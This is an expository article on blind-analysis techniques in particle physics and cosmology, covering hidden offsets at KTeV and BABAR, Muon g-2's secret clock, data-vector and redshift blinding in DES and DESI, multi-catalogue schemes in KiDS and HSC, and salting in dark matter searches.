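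KTeV's fitting program displayed ±ε′/ε + *C*, with both the sign and the constant *C* hidden. It drew *C* from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60 × 10⁻⁴, 30 to 60 times the target precision. The physicists could still choose their cuts, subtract backgrounds and compare data with simulation for each type of decay, but they could not form the double ratio by hand, since that would have revealed the true value and, by subtraction, the offset. This was a minor restriction, because they analyzed the charged and neutral decays almost separately. They had to remove the hidden sign early to evaluate the systematic uncertainties fully. They removed the offset one week before announcing the result.

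Physicists have since hidden other single numbers this way, including the mass of the W boson, and cosmologists have added offsets to the parameters of their models.

An offset was not enough for BABAR, because physicists could estimate the answer from its plots. The collaboration wanted to measure sin 2β, which sets the size of a difference between the decays of B mesons and those of their antiparticles. Other measurements pointed to a value of about 0.7. The accelerator produced B mesons in pairs. The physicists identified one member of each pair from its decay products, measured how much earlier or later the other decayed, and plotted these time differences separately for the two kinds of B meson. If sin 2β were zero, the two curves would look alike. Otherwise, one curve leans toward positive times and the other toward negative times, and Roodman notes that a physicist can see the rough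 size and sign of the effect by eye.

The physicists still needed to look at the decay times to check that the curve in their fit had the right shape. At first they plotted an altered time. They flipped one of the two curves left to right, which put it almost on top of the other. They then multiplied the times for both curves by a hidden plus or minus sign and shifted them by a hidden amount, so that nobody could tell where zero was. A small difference between the curves remained, but it came from the lifetimes of charm particles, not the effect they were measuring. The fit itself used the true times.

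The analysts also could not draw the fitted curve over the data, because a smooth curve would have revealed the asymmetry that the scatter in the data points obscured. They plotted the residuals instead, the differences between the data and the curve. By BABAR's third public result, they had switched to the simpler method of plotting both kinds of B meson together. The asymmetry cancels in the sum, and the combined plot was good enough for checking the fit.

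### The wrong clock at Fermilab

The muon is a heavy, short-lived relative of the electron, and it behaves like a tiny magnet. A number called *g* gives the magnet's strength. In the simplest theory *g* is exactly 2, but particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise it by about 0.1%. Physicists express this excess as the anomaly, *a* = (*g* − 2)/2. Unknown particles would also contribute to it, so a precise measurement tests whether the Standard Model is complete. An experiment at Brookhaven found an anomaly 2.4 parts per million above the prediction, a gap of more than 3.5 sigma by the time theorists had refined their calculation. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab used the same 14-metre ring magnet to check this result. Its members all knew which value would suggest new physics and which would not, and the two differed by only a few parts per million.

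In the ring, the muon's spin turns slightly faster than its direction of travel, and the two realign about every 27 turns, according to Cushman in *Muon's Escalating Challenge to the Standard Model*. Muons decay to positrons, and the detectors catch more high-energy positrons when the spin points forward, so the count rises and falls about 229,000 times a second. The physicists fit a wave to this count to get its frequency. They measure the magnetic field separately, through the frequency at which protons in water precess in it. The anomaly is proportional to the ratio of the two frequencies. Cushman, who had worked on the Brookhaven experiment, points out that this ratio made a new kind of blinding possible, because hiding either frequency hides the answer.

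A frequency is the number of cycles divided by the time, so the experiment's physicists could hide it by hiding the speed of a clock. The electronics that record the positrons run from a clock that should tick at 40 MHz. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clock ran instead at an unknown rate between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. If the true rate is 39.998 MHz, an analyst who assumes 40 MHz will get a frequency that is 50 parts per million too high. This offset multiplies the answer, while KTeV's was added to it, but the effect is almost the same for such a small change. Data taken with the same clock setting can still be compared.

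Anyone who could compare that clock with an ordinary one would learn the offset. A thesis from the experiment, *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020), describes how the clock's crate was covered and locked, and how Fermilab scientists outside the experiment checked it weekly. A second hidden clock, with its own link to GPS, let the experimenters monitor the first for drift without learning its frequency.

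Two people outside the collaboration kept the clock's frequency secret. Gizmodo identified them as Joe Lykken, Fermilab's deputy director of research, and his deputy Greg Bock. After the first run, the frequency was in two sealed envelopes, one marked with each man's name, which Lykken said were in his office. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), the clock was given a secret offset before each run, and the two would reveal it only after the collaboration had agreed unanimously that the analysis was ready. The clock is reset for each run because once the physicists learn the offset for one run, they could use it to unblind any other run with the same setting.

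### A separate offset for each team

Several teams analyzed the same positrons by different methods. Even with the clock hidden, they could have drifted toward one another's answers, so each team added its own offset. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (Albahri, Anastasi and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team chooses a phrase, which a standard program turns into the seed of a random-number generator. The generator draws an offset that is equally likely to fall anywhere from −24 to +24 parts per million, with a slightly blurred edge, and the program adds it to the frequency that the team's fit displays.

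If two teams display *x*₁ + *D*₁ and *x*₂ + *D*₂, no one can tell from the difference whether they agree. Once each team had finished its analysis, including its cross-checks and systematic uncertainties, all of them switched to a common offset that was still secret, so they could compare results without knowing the answer. Klein and Roodman recommend this order, which also addresses Oser's complaint that a second team may stop work as soon as its result matches the first team's. The Brookhaven experiment had done much the same. According to the review *Muon g-2*, each analyst there presented early results with a personal secret offset, and the analysts of the magnetic field kept one too.

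In the last round of analysis, comparing results under a common offset showed that two of the seven results in the final average needed small fixes to their beam modelling. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fixes changed the results by a few parts per billion, compared with a statistical uncertainty of 114 parts per billion. The teams saw one another's results before making the fixes, so the results were no longer fully independent, but the offset prevented anyone from using the comparison to move the average toward the theoretical prediction or the Brookhaven measurement.

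The physicists could do several other checks while blind, because the offsets do not affect these tests. They fitted the frequency separately for each detector station, for different positron energies and for different starting and ending times, and found only random scatter. The fit to their largest dataset had a chi-squared of 4,007, where about 4,097 was expected.

### Opening the envelope

The first opening took place by video on 25 February 2021. Magnetics Magazine's *Game Changer* reports that most of the more than 200 members attended, and that two leading members opened an envelope and entered the secret frequency into their computers. Everyone could see at once that the result agreed with Brookhaven's. "Until then we had no idea," the physicist Rebecca Chislett says in Scientific American's *Long-Awaited Muon Measurement Boosts Evidence for New Physics*. The combined result of the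 two experiments was 4.2 sigma above the prediction of the time.

The collaboration unblinded its last three years of data at a meeting on 20 May 2025 (Lusiani, 2025) and published the result in June. The table gives the anomaly in units of 10⁻¹¹.

| Source | Anomaly | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction, 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Brookhaven | 116,592,092 | 63 |
| Fermilab, first run (2021) | 116,592,040 | 54 |
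| Fermilab, all six runs (2025) | 116,592,070.5 | 14.8 |

The final uncertainty is 127 parts per billion, below Fermilab's goal of 140. The 2025 value is higher than the 2021 value by a little over half of the 2021 error bar.

The analysis left plenty of room for bias. Corrections for the motion of the beam and for brief disturbances of the magnetic field shifted the last dataset's result by a total of 572 parts per billion, about four times its final uncertainty. The largest correction, for electric fields in the ring, was 347 parts per billion. The physicists had to judge the size of each correction, and without blinding they would have known whether it moved the result toward the Brookhaven measurement or toward the theoretical prediction.

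### How large the offset should be

The clock's possible settings cover a range of 50 parts per million, about 20 times the gap between Brookhaven's measurement and the 2020 prediction and about 400 times the final uncertainty. Each team chose its own offset from almost the same range. One team's fit to part of the first run gave −16.01 ± 0.68 parts per million relative to a reference frequency. Because both offsets were hidden and could be that large, nobody could tell from this number whether the result was closer to Brookhaven's measurement or to the prediction.

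An offset that is too small hides very little. If the only offset had been between −1 and +1 part per million and the display had matched Brookhaven's value, the true value would have been within 1 part per million of Brookhaven's, and so at least 1.4 parts per million from the prediction. Klein and Roodman advise drawing the offset from a bell curve wide enough to cover the earlier measurements and the predictions. KTeV used a width of 60 × 10⁻⁴, four times the highest prediction they cite.

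A sharp limit on the offset can also reveal something about the true value. If the offset can never exceed 24 and the displayed value is 26, the true value must be at least 2. The Muon g-2 offsets have a blurred limit, a bell-curve tail with a width of 1 part per million, which makes such deductions less certain. A displayed value far from the limit allows no such deduction.

A very large offset can defeat the purpose. If Igor's screen shows a lifetime of 9 microseconds but his plot shows most of the particles gone within 3, he can estimate the true lifetime from the plot and so roughly work out the offset. The blinding then hides only the detail he can't read from the plot. A large error in a real clock is worse, because it distorts everything else the clock times. Muons in the Fermilab ring live for about 64.4 microseconds on average, because their speed stretches their lifetime. If the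 clock were 1% slow, the fits would return about 63.8 microseconds, and the physicists would notice. A clock 75 parts per million slow would change the lifetime by only 0.005 microseconds. They could not predict the lifetime closely enough to notice that, since it depends on the muons' momenta, which vary by about 0.1%.

### Hiding it in hardware or in software

Software offsets are easy to add, and each team can have its own. The experimenters can remove them in stages, as KTeV did with its hidden sign. But they protect only analysts who choose to use them. An analyst with the raw data can write a new fit without the offset, and one with the blinding program and the phrase can print the number. A hidden clock prevents both, because the data files contain the wrong times.

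The drawbacks of a hardware offset are that experimenters have to set it before they take data and can't give different teams different values. They also need to know that it stays constant, because unnoticed clock drift would permanently damage the data. If everyone lost the true frequency, nobody could turn the data into a result.

Klein and Roodman think most modern experiments are too complex to blind by hiding the true value of a single part of the apparatus, often because the physicists need that value for calibration long before the analysis ends. They describe one good exception, a 1985 test of Newton's law of gravity at the University of California, Irvine. The group measured the twist that nearby masses exerted on a hanging balance and looked for departures from Newton's law as small as one part in 10,000. The experimenters knew one 43-gram mass only to 1%, and somebody outside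 the group held the exact figure. They said they wanted to avoid "slackening of analysis effort" once their answer began to look right. They later improved the analysis and published the improvements along with the result they had obtained before making them.

### Answers that are not one number

Some measurements produce a curve instead of a single number. The Muon Scattering Experiment (MUSE) fires muons and electrons at protons to measure the proton's radius, which physicists get from how quickly the scattering falls off as the particles are deflected more strongly. Multiplying every count by the same secret factor would change the height of the curve but not its slope, so the radius would still be visible. To hide it, the blinding has to distort the counts by different amounts at different angles. Bernauer, Cline and colleagues (2023), in *Blinding for precision scattering experiments*,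 use MUSE as their case study and argue that each experiment needs its own scheme. They add that blinding should prevent anyone from accidentally releasing a result before the analysis is final.

The theorists who calculate the muon's anomaly face the same temptation as the experimenters. The hardest part of the prediction is the effect of quarks and gluons, which can be calculated with lattice QCD, a method that solves the equations by computer on a grid of points in space and time. In 2021 about half a dozen groups were racing to do this, according to Scientific American. Each group could see the others' results, the Brookhaven measurement and the older prediction, and had to choose how to extrapolate from a coarse grid to zero spacing. In 2025 the theorists who compile the Standard Model prediction adopted lattice results for this part, and the prediction moved into agreement with the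 measured value.

Lattice groups usually hide their answer by multiplying by a secret factor instead of adding a constant, because the raw output is a long list of numbers and the answer scales with all of them. Whoever holds the key multiplies the whole list by the factor before the analysts receive it. Ratios between subsets are unchanged, as differences are with an added offset. The RBC and UKQCD collaborations published a blinded calculation of part of the quark contribution in 2023. Their members had already seen unblinded data from the coarser grids, so anyone could have found a single factor by dividing the new numbers by the old ones. The collaborations therefore made the factor depend on the grid spacing, so that knowing it for the coarse grids did not reveal it for the finest one or for the final answer.

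## Altering the data in cosmological surveys

Lattice theorists can hide an answer by multiplying their raw output by one secret factor, because every number in that output scales with the answer. Cosmologists also fit a model to a long list of numbers, but each number depends on the answer in its own way, so multiplying them all by the same factor would usually give a list that no universe could produce. They instead calculate how the list would change if the universe were slightly different, and change the real data by that amount.

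### Why a box or an offset is not enough

The Dark Energy Survey (DES) photographed 5,000 square degrees of the southern sky over six years. Its members use two effects to infer how matter is spread through the universe. Galaxies gather where there is more matter, and matter in front of a distant galaxy bends its light and slightly stretches its image, an effect called *weak lensing*. Most galaxies wouldn't look round even without lensing, so the stretching appears only as a slight tendency for galaxies close together on the sky to line up.

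A *correlation function* measures tendencies like this at each separation on the sky. DES combines three, which compare positions with positions, shapes with shapes, and positions with shapes. The results form the data vector, the list of summary measurements to which cosmologists fit a model. *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments* (Muir, Bernstein and colleagues, 2020) uses a data vector with 457 entries and a model with 27 adjustable parameters for its tests. Seven of the parameters describe the universe, and the other 20 describe complications such as errors in the galaxies' estimated distances.

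Cosmologists can't hide part of this list as a signal region and test the analysis on the rest, because nearly every entry carries some information about the universe and they also need the entries to check for faults.

They also know that unexpected values of two parameters would be news. One is S8, which measures how clumpy matter is. It equals σ8 × √(Ωm/0.3), where σ8 is the typical variation in density between large regions of space and Ωm is the share of the cosmic energy budget that is matter. The Planck satellite's map of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, implies an S8 of 0.832 ± 0.013 if the standard model of cosmology is correct. Weak-lensing surveys have tended to find lower values, and a real difference would mean that the standard model is missing something. The other parameter is *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, which is exactly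 −1 if dark energy never changes.

Adding an offset to the final S8 value would leave the data vector visible. Muir and colleagues point out that anyone could then plot theoretical predictions over the measurements and see which cosmology fits them.

### Three places to make the change

Brieden, Gil-Marín and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Observers of the Sky*, sort the methods by how early in the analysis they act.

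The latest stage at which analysts can apply blinding is the final parameters. Muir and colleagues trace blinding in cosmology to a 2006 analysis by Conley and colleagues of Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars so uniform in brightness that how faint they appear indicates their distance. The software added unknown offsets to the densities of matter and dark energy, which hid the true values until the analysts unblinded. Many supernova teams have since used variations of this method. DES also hid its final parameters in the combined analysis of its first year of data.

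This method is quick to apply, but Muir and colleagues consider it too weak a form of blinding because an analyst can recover the true values in one step, as with any software offset.

The earliest practical stage for altering the data is the catalogue, which lists each galaxy's position, shape and estimated distance. Brieden and colleagues cite the Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS), which altered galaxy shapes in one weak-lensing analysis. Similarly, when DES analysed only the shapes from its first year of data, it multiplied all of them by one secret factor. This has roughly the same effect as changing σ8, though only on scales where matter is not too strongly clumped. Muir and colleagues say that altering the data earlier, at the image stage, is probably impossible unless someone replaces the real images with simulated ones.

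Analysts can also alter the data vector, which is computed from the catalogue and then used to fit the cosmological parameters. To see the true result, an analyst would have to find the original data vector and rerun the fit, which is hard to do by accident. Muir and colleagues chose this stage for DES because they could not find a way to alter the catalogue that kept galaxy positions and shapes consistent.

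### Shifting the data vector

Let *d* be the measured data vector and *M* the theoretical prediction for a given universe. The key-holder chooses a known reference universe and a secret shift in its parameters, and gives the analysts

*d*′ = *d* + *M*(ref + shift) − *M*(ref).

The software already computes *M* to fit the data, so the method needs little new code. Suppose a signal is proportional to S8 squared and equals 10.0 when S8 is 0.80. The survey measures 10.2, so the true S8 is 0.80 × √1.02, or 0.808. The secret shift raises S8 from 0.80 to 0.83, where the theory predicts 10.76. The software adds the difference, 0.76, to the measured value, and the analysts receive 10.96, from which they calculate an S8 of 0.838.

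An ordinary offset could have given the same 0.838. Altering the data has an advantage when the survey measures a second quantity, for example one that is proportional to S8 and equals 20.0 when S8 is 0.80. If S8 is really 0.808, this quantity should be 20.2.

| Case | First signal | Its S8 | Second signal | Its S8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True data | 10.20 | 0.808 | 20.20 | 0.808 |
| Key-holder shifts only the first signal | 10.96 | 0.838 | 20.20 | 0.808 |
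| Key-holder shifts both with the formula | 10.96 | 0.838 | 20.95 | 0.838 |
| Same, but the second signal was mismeasured as 21.00 | 10.96 | 0.838 | 21.75 | 0.870 |

When the key-holder shifts only one signal, the two signals give different values, and the analysts may waste months looking for a fault or guess the shift. When the key-holder shifts both, the signals agree, but on the wrong value. If the instrument also has a fault that makes the second signal too large, the unblinded data might give 0.808 and 0.840, and the blinded data 0.838 and 0.870. The gap is 0.032 either way, so the analysts can find and correct the fault without knowing the true value.

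Muir and colleagues add the shift because multiplying would also rescale the random noise and behave unpredictably wherever an entry is close to zero.

### Where the formula breaks down

In the toy case, S8 rose by 0.0297 instead of 0.030 because the formula is exact only if the data vary linearly with the parameters, and the first signal depends on a square. If the truth lies a distance *t* from the reference and the secret shift is *s*, the blinded signal is too small by an amount proportional to *ts*. With *t* = 0.008 and *s* = 0.03, the error is negligible.

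The disagreement grows if the reference is far from the truth. Suppose S8 were really 0.60. The first signal would go from 5.63 to 6.39, which gives an S8 of 0.639, and the second from 15.00 to 15.75, which gives 0.630. The analysts would see a disagreement of almost 0.01, caused entirely by the blinding.

Muir and colleagues tested the blinding method on 100 simulated data vectors, each with its own true universe and its own secret shift. The shifts went up to 0.12 in σ8, about three times the expected error bar, and up to 0.5 in *w*. They fitted the model to each data vector before and after blinding and recorded how much the fit worsened, measured by chi-squared. They set a limit of 30 on the increase because random noise alone makes chi-squared vary by about 29 for 430 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of entries minus the number of fitted parameters). Every increase was well below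 the limit, and in one case a shift of −0.117 in σ8 and +0.314 in *w* raised chi-squared by only 1.86.

In a harder test they also drew the 20 other parameters and the neutrino density from wide ranges, and 4 of the 100 cases exceeded the limit. The true universes in those cases lay much farther from the reference than earlier surveys would allow. Choosing a sensible reference should avoid such cases, and the problem should shrink as surveys improve. If error bars, secret shifts and the range of plausible universes all halve, the damage to the fit falls by a factor of four.

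In two cases in the first test, the blinding also pushed some parameters describing how galaxies trace matter against the edge of their permitted range, which the limit did not catch. Analysts usually treat this as a sign of a fault, so the blinding could cause a false alarm. Muir and colleagues suggest that one designated team member could check whether the blinding was responsible, or that the key-holder could prepare several blinded versions of the data with different reference universes and accept the data if any of them fits well.

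The DES script applies the shift automatically when it measures the correlation functions. Muir and colleagues say the method still depends on trust, because anyone with the blinding program can feed it a list of zeros and read off the shift. Unblinding requires a slow new fit to the original data, and they suggest this delay may help by making busy people stop and consider whether the analysis is ready.

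Analysts are also limited in what they can check while blind. The table's two signals should agree only if the theory that connects them is right. Muir and colleagues give the example of splitting supernovae into a nearby half and a distant half and requiring both to imply the same universe. If the theory is wrong, the halves will disagree even if nobody has made a mistake. In effect, this is how astronomers discovered dark energy, since the supernovae didn't fit a universe without it. A team that insisted on agreement would have held back the discovery and kept looking for a bug. Collaborations therefore have to decide beforehand which disagreements to treat as errors and which to report as results.

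In 2020, Sellentin proposed another method, which keeps the measurements the same but alters their stated uncertainties so that the fit gives different cosmological parameters. Muir and colleagues note that nobody had yet shown whether this preserves the results of all the usual checks.

### Moving the galaxies

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, measures the *redshift* of each galaxy, the fraction by which the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. Redshift indicates distance, so DESI can map galaxies in three dimensions. The plan is to measure about 40 million galaxies over 14,000 square degrees of sky.

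One of its main targets is a pattern called *baryon acoustic oscillations*. Sound waves in the early universe left a slight excess of galaxy pairs about 490 million light-years apart. Cosmologists use this distance as a ruler. By measuring how large it appears at different redshifts, they can work out how the universe has expanded.

Cosmologists have to assume a cosmological model to convert a redshift into a distance, and Brieden and colleagues use this step to blind the data. Their software converts each galaxy's redshift to a distance under a secret model, converts that distance back to a redshift under a reference model, and writes the new redshift in the catalogue.

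Suppose the reference universe is 31% matter and the secret one 28%. A galaxy at redshift 0.800 is 9.40 billion light-years away in the reference universe and 9.55 billion in the secret one. In the reference universe, a galaxy 9.55 billion light-years away has a redshift of about 0.816, so the software replaces 0.800 with 0.816. The analysts then convert 0.816 to a distance using the reference universe and place the galaxy at 9.55 billion light-years.

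The galaxy's position on the sky has not changed, so a ruler across the line of sight now looks 1.5% longer. A ruler along the line of sight looks 3% longer, because the separation between neighbouring galaxies in that direction has stretched by a different amount. The analysts measure both lengths and infer the wrong expansion history. All galaxies at the same redshift move by the same amount, so the catalogue still looks like it came from a possible universe.

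Brieden and colleagues leave the galaxies' sky positions unchanged because surveys like DESI choose their galaxies from existing photographs, so the positions are already known. Altering them would also interfere with the corrections for uneven observing conditions across the sky.

A second shift hides how quickly matter is clumping. Galaxies fall toward denser regions, and this motion raises or lowers their redshifts by an amount that depends on the *growth rate*. The software estimates each galaxy's motion from the crowding of galaxies around it, subtracts the motion expected at the reference growth rate and adds the motion expected at a secret rate. If the true growth rate is 0.82, the reference 0.80 and the secret rate 0.75, the analysts should measure about 0.82 − 0.80 + 0.75 = 0.77. This is the same sum as in the data-vector formula, but the software applies it galaxy by galaxy.

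Because the blinding alters the catalogue itself, it covers every quantity that analysts later calculate from it. The key-holder can also predict roughly how the shifts will change the final parameters. Brieden and colleagues suggest that the collaboration use this prediction for a fast first unblinding, correcting the blinded results with a formula while it reruns the full analysis on the original catalogue. They tested the scheme on simulated catalogues and on real data from BOSS, an earlier galaxy survey.

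### DESI's version and its tests

*Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme* (Andrade, Mena-Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes how DESI used this scheme for its first data release. DESI's secret universe differs from the reference in *w*₀ and *w*ₐ, which describe dark energy today and how it has changed. These differences determine both shifts to the redshifts. To hide a possible irregularity in the density pattern of the very early universe, the software also gives galaxies secret weights that imitate the effect of such an irregularity on the largest scales.

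The key-holder may only use a pair of values that changes the apparent size of the ruler by at most 3% in either direction over redshifts from 0.4 to 2.1, and the growth rate by at most 10%. These limits roughly match the precision of measurements before DESI, so the blinded universe is always plausible to cosmologists. The collaboration generated 1,000 pairs within the limits and had one drawn at random for all its galaxies. A separate method covers the light of distant quasars, which DESI uses to map hydrogen gas.

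Andrade and colleagues blinded one simulated catalogue 16 ways, combining each of eight pairs of dark-energy values with two values for the early irregularity. They measured the average size of the ruler and the ratio of its lengths along and across the line of sight, and compared each with the value expected from the secret shift. For one sample of bright red galaxies, the average size was between 0% and 1.2% above the expected value, with an error bar of about 1.3%. The ratio was within 1.4% of its expected value, with an error bar of nearly 4%. The scheme therefore moves the answer by about the intended amount.

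Their evidence on the quality of the fits is a little weaker than their summary suggests. They report that chi-squared always stayed within two standard deviations of the average over the 16 versions. But in their figures for the red galaxies, one version has a chi-squared of 2.38 per degree of freedom, nearly three standard deviations above the average (the average is 1.27 and the standard deviation about 0.4). Chance alone would produce a fit that poor only a few times in a million. The ruler still came out close to the expected size, and the version with the same dark-energy shift but the other early-universe value gave 1.48, so the problem may be with one fit and not with the method. But an analyst who saw 2.38 in the real blinded data would have had to investigate it.

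In a fuller analysis, which uses the overall shape of the clustering as well as the ruler, the parameter that describes the slope of the clustering pattern came out differently for the two early-universe values. Andrade and colleagues expected this, because the slope and the early-universe quantity affect the largest scales in similar ways. Blinding one quantity can therefore disturb another that the analysts are not trying to hide.

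Simulations can't include everything in a real survey, so the collaboration also tested the scheme on its real data, which it had already blinded once. Andrade and colleagues added a second, known layer of blinding, using a pair of values at the edge of the permitted range. They could remove this layer without revealing the first. They then fitted the ruler in different ways, and the results mostly agreed within one sigma. Multiplying the results from before the second layer by the expected shift did not give quite the same answer as analysing the doubly blinded catalogue. The quick formula is therefore good enough for a first look, but the final results require the full analysis.

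DESI's main measurements compare pairs of galaxies. Cosmologists can also compare triplets with a statistic called the *bispectrum*, which contains information that pairs miss. The growth shift, which imitates galaxy motions, is approximate, so it could have worked for pairs and still left a mismatch in triplets. Novell-Masot, Gil-Marín and colleagues (2024), in *Catalog-level blinding on the bispectrum for DESI-like galaxy surveys*, checked this with 25 simulations of red galaxies. They made 25 blinded catalogues for each of three tests. The first applied only the growth shift, in simple cubes of space. The second applied only the distance shift to catalogues with DESI's sky coverage, and the third applied both shifts to those catalogues.

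The blinding shifted the growth rate by −0.068 from a reference of 0.8 in the cubes, and by +0.060 in the catalogues with realistic sky coverage. In those catalogues it also shifted the two measures of the ruler's size by −0.013. Novell-Masot and colleagues conclude that the blinding does not harm the parameter estimates when the analysis includes triplets. They tried only one shift in the ruler's size, reasoning that its effect is purely geometrical. For the triplets in the realistic catalogues, they used only the average over directions, because nobody had a good enough correction for the survey's boundaries to include the variation with direction.

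### Several catalogues, one of them real

Two weak-lensing surveys hide the real data among altered versions. For the KiDS results published in 2021, analysts received three versions of the galaxy catalogue with different galaxy shapes, only one of which was real, and ran the whole analysis on all three. Matthias Bartelmann, an astrophysicist outside the collaboration, held the key and told them at the end which version was real.

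The Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC) survey, on the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, also prepares three versions, which differ in the calibration factor that converts the measured shapes of galaxies into the strength of lensing. The survey encrypts the factors, and a designated key-holder can decrypt them. Each analysis team also has its own additional factor, which its leader removes before the analysis. Without this additional factor, two teams could identify the real version by comparing their catalogues, since only the real one would be the same for both.

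With this method the collaboration finishes its result before it unblinds. The key-holder identifies the unaltered version, and its numbers go into the paper without another run of the fit that might reveal a new problem. But the analysts do three times the computing, and they know that the real result is one of only three values. If those values are 0.72, 0.77 and 0.82, someone who trusts Planck may guess that 0.82 is real and worry less about its faults. Analysts would also recognize an altered catalogue if it fit the theory noticeably worse than the others.

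As with a plain offset, the analysts can still see which way a change to the analysis moves the result. If a new method raises S8 in all three versions, it has almost certainly raised the unblinded value too. Shifted data vectors and altered redshifts also leave the direction of a change visible.

### The record so far

*The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (Anbajagane, Chang and colleagues, 2025) added a fourth weak-lensing survey to the three that cosmologists usually compare. DECADE uses 107 million galaxies from 5,412 square degrees outside the DES area, in images that many other projects had taken with the DES camera. The team rewrote and retested most of the software and blinded the data vector. The table gives the S8 values that Anbajagane and colleagues report from galaxy shapes alone.

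| Survey | What the key-holder altered | S8 |
|---|---|---|
| DES, first three years | Data vector | 0.759 (+0.025, −0.023) |
| KiDS, 2021 | Galaxy shapes, in three versions | 0.759 (+0.024, −0.021) |
| HSC, first three years | Shape calibration, in three versions | 0.769 (+0.031, −0.034) |
| DECADE | Data vector | 0.791 (+0.027, −0.032) |

If the first three values were independent and their error bars correct, they would agree this closely only about 4% of the time. The same pattern made Croft and Dailey suspicious of published dark-energy values. Here, though, the analysts could not see how close their results were to those of the other surveys, so they are unlikely to have steered toward one another. Anbajagane and colleagues note that the three surveys overlap on the sky. The surveys also share many methods, and for both reasons their results should scatter less than independent ones.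 DECADE, which shares no sky with DES, gave a slightly higher value.

Blinding is less effective when part of the answer is already public. Gomes, Sugiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results*, combined a statistic based on pairs of galaxy shapes with one based on triplets, using the survey's first three years of data. They found S8 = 0.780 ± 0.015, which is 2.3 sigma from the Planck value. They used a blinding procedure, but the result from pairs alone had been published about three years earlier. The combined value was therefore roughly predictable, so the procedure could hide only the contribution of the triplets.

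KiDS published the analysis of its complete data in 2025 and found S8 = 0.815 (+0.016, −0.021), which agrees with Planck to within one sigma. The collaboration attributes most of the rise since its 2021 result to better estimates of the galaxies' distances, together with new data and improved image processing. The 2021 and 2025 analyses were both blind. In early 2026, DES published a result that combines lensing and clustering from all six years of its data and found S8 = 0.789 ± 0.012.

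DESI's blinding hid the values of the two dark-energy parameters behind what later became its most discussed result. The collaboration published its first measurements of the ruler in 2024 and a second set in 2025. The second set, combined with data on the microwave background, favored changing dark energy over constant dark energy by 3.1 sigma. Analysts who knew this while choosing how to fit the ruler would have had a strong reason to prefer one choice over another.

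Teams that measure the microwave background usually withhold comparisons instead of altering the data. For their 2025 releases, the Atacama Cosmology Telescope (ACT) and South Pole Telescope (SPT) teams first tested whether their maps agreed with each other across frequencies and observing periods, and only then looked at what the maps implied about the universe. This works because many of these tests don't require a cosmological model. Withholding comparisons protects less than shifting the data vector, since anyone who plots the measurements next to Planck's published curve can see the answer.

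Some of cosmology's most disputed measurements came from analyses without any blinding. In 2011 Adam Riess and colleagues measured the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe, as 73.8 ± 2.4 kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.26 million light-years). Planck's later value, about 67, started a dispute that continues. In a reanalysis of the 2011 data published in 2017, Bonnie Zhang and colleagues hid the Hubble constant from themselves until after the first round of peer review. They found 72.5 ± 3.2, a slightly lower value with an error bar about a third larger. The difference is well within the uncertainty, so the reanalysis gives no sign that bias produced the high value, but it could not have detected a bias of one or two units.

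## Planting fake events in dark matter data

A cosmological survey measures millions of galaxies, so no single galaxy matters much, but a search for dark matter can depend on one event. SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the physicists of LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), a detector in South Dakota with seven tonnes of liquid xenon at its centre, announced a single particle interaction that was hard to explain with known backgrounds. *Inelastic Self-interacting Dark Matter and LUX-ZEPLIN 248 keV Event* (2026) gives the collaboration's figures for the event as a local significance of 3.4 sigma and a global significance of 2.6 sigma, which implies a trials factor of about 14. Physicists want to inspect the raw recording of such an event by eye, which exposes them to the selection bias that Klein and Roodman warn about in rare-decay searches.

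LZ looks for weakly interacting massive particles (WIMPs), a hypothetical form of dark matter. A WIMP would strike a xenon nucleus and make it recoil (a *nuclear recoil*). Most of the background comes from radioactive decays, whose radiation strikes electrons instead (*electron recoils*). Both kinds of recoil produce a flash of light and knock electrons loose. An electric field pulls these electrons up into a layer of gas, where they cause a second flash. Nuclear recoils produce a smaller second flash for the same first flash, so the ratio of the two separates signal from most of the background.

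Physicists therefore know where on a plot of the two flashes a WIMP should appear, and they could hide that region. But events caused by detector faults can also appear there. For example, two unrelated flashes that occur close together look like one event. *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019), a thesis on LZ and its predecessor LUX, warns that many unanticipated faults can go unnoticed. If the region is hidden, the analysts first see these events when they open it, which is too late to design an unbiased cut that removes them.

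*Salting* lets analysts see the signal region. The key-holder mixes fake signal-like events into the real data, and the analysts study every event without knowing which ones are fake. If an analyst loosens a cut to keep a promising candidate, that candidate may be fake.

### Building the fakes and guarding the list

The fake events have to look real to experienced analysts. LUX physicists built theirs from recordings of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that they had mixed into the xenon to calibrate the detector. They set some of these recordings aside so that the analysts would not recognise them. Tritium decays produce electron recoils, while a WIMP would produce a nuclear recoil, so a whole tritium event would not pass for a WIMP. The physicists therefore paired the first flash from one event with the second flash from another, so that their relative sizes matched those of a nuclear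 recoil. LZ physicists take the first flash from tritium and the second from a neutron source, since neutrons also strike nuclei.

CDMSlite, a search for lighter dark matter particles, used simulated pulses instead. The experiment numbers its events in sequence, so added events would have needed numbers of their own. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) describes how the physicists avoided this problem by replacing the pulses in randomly chosen real events and keeping the original times and trigger records.

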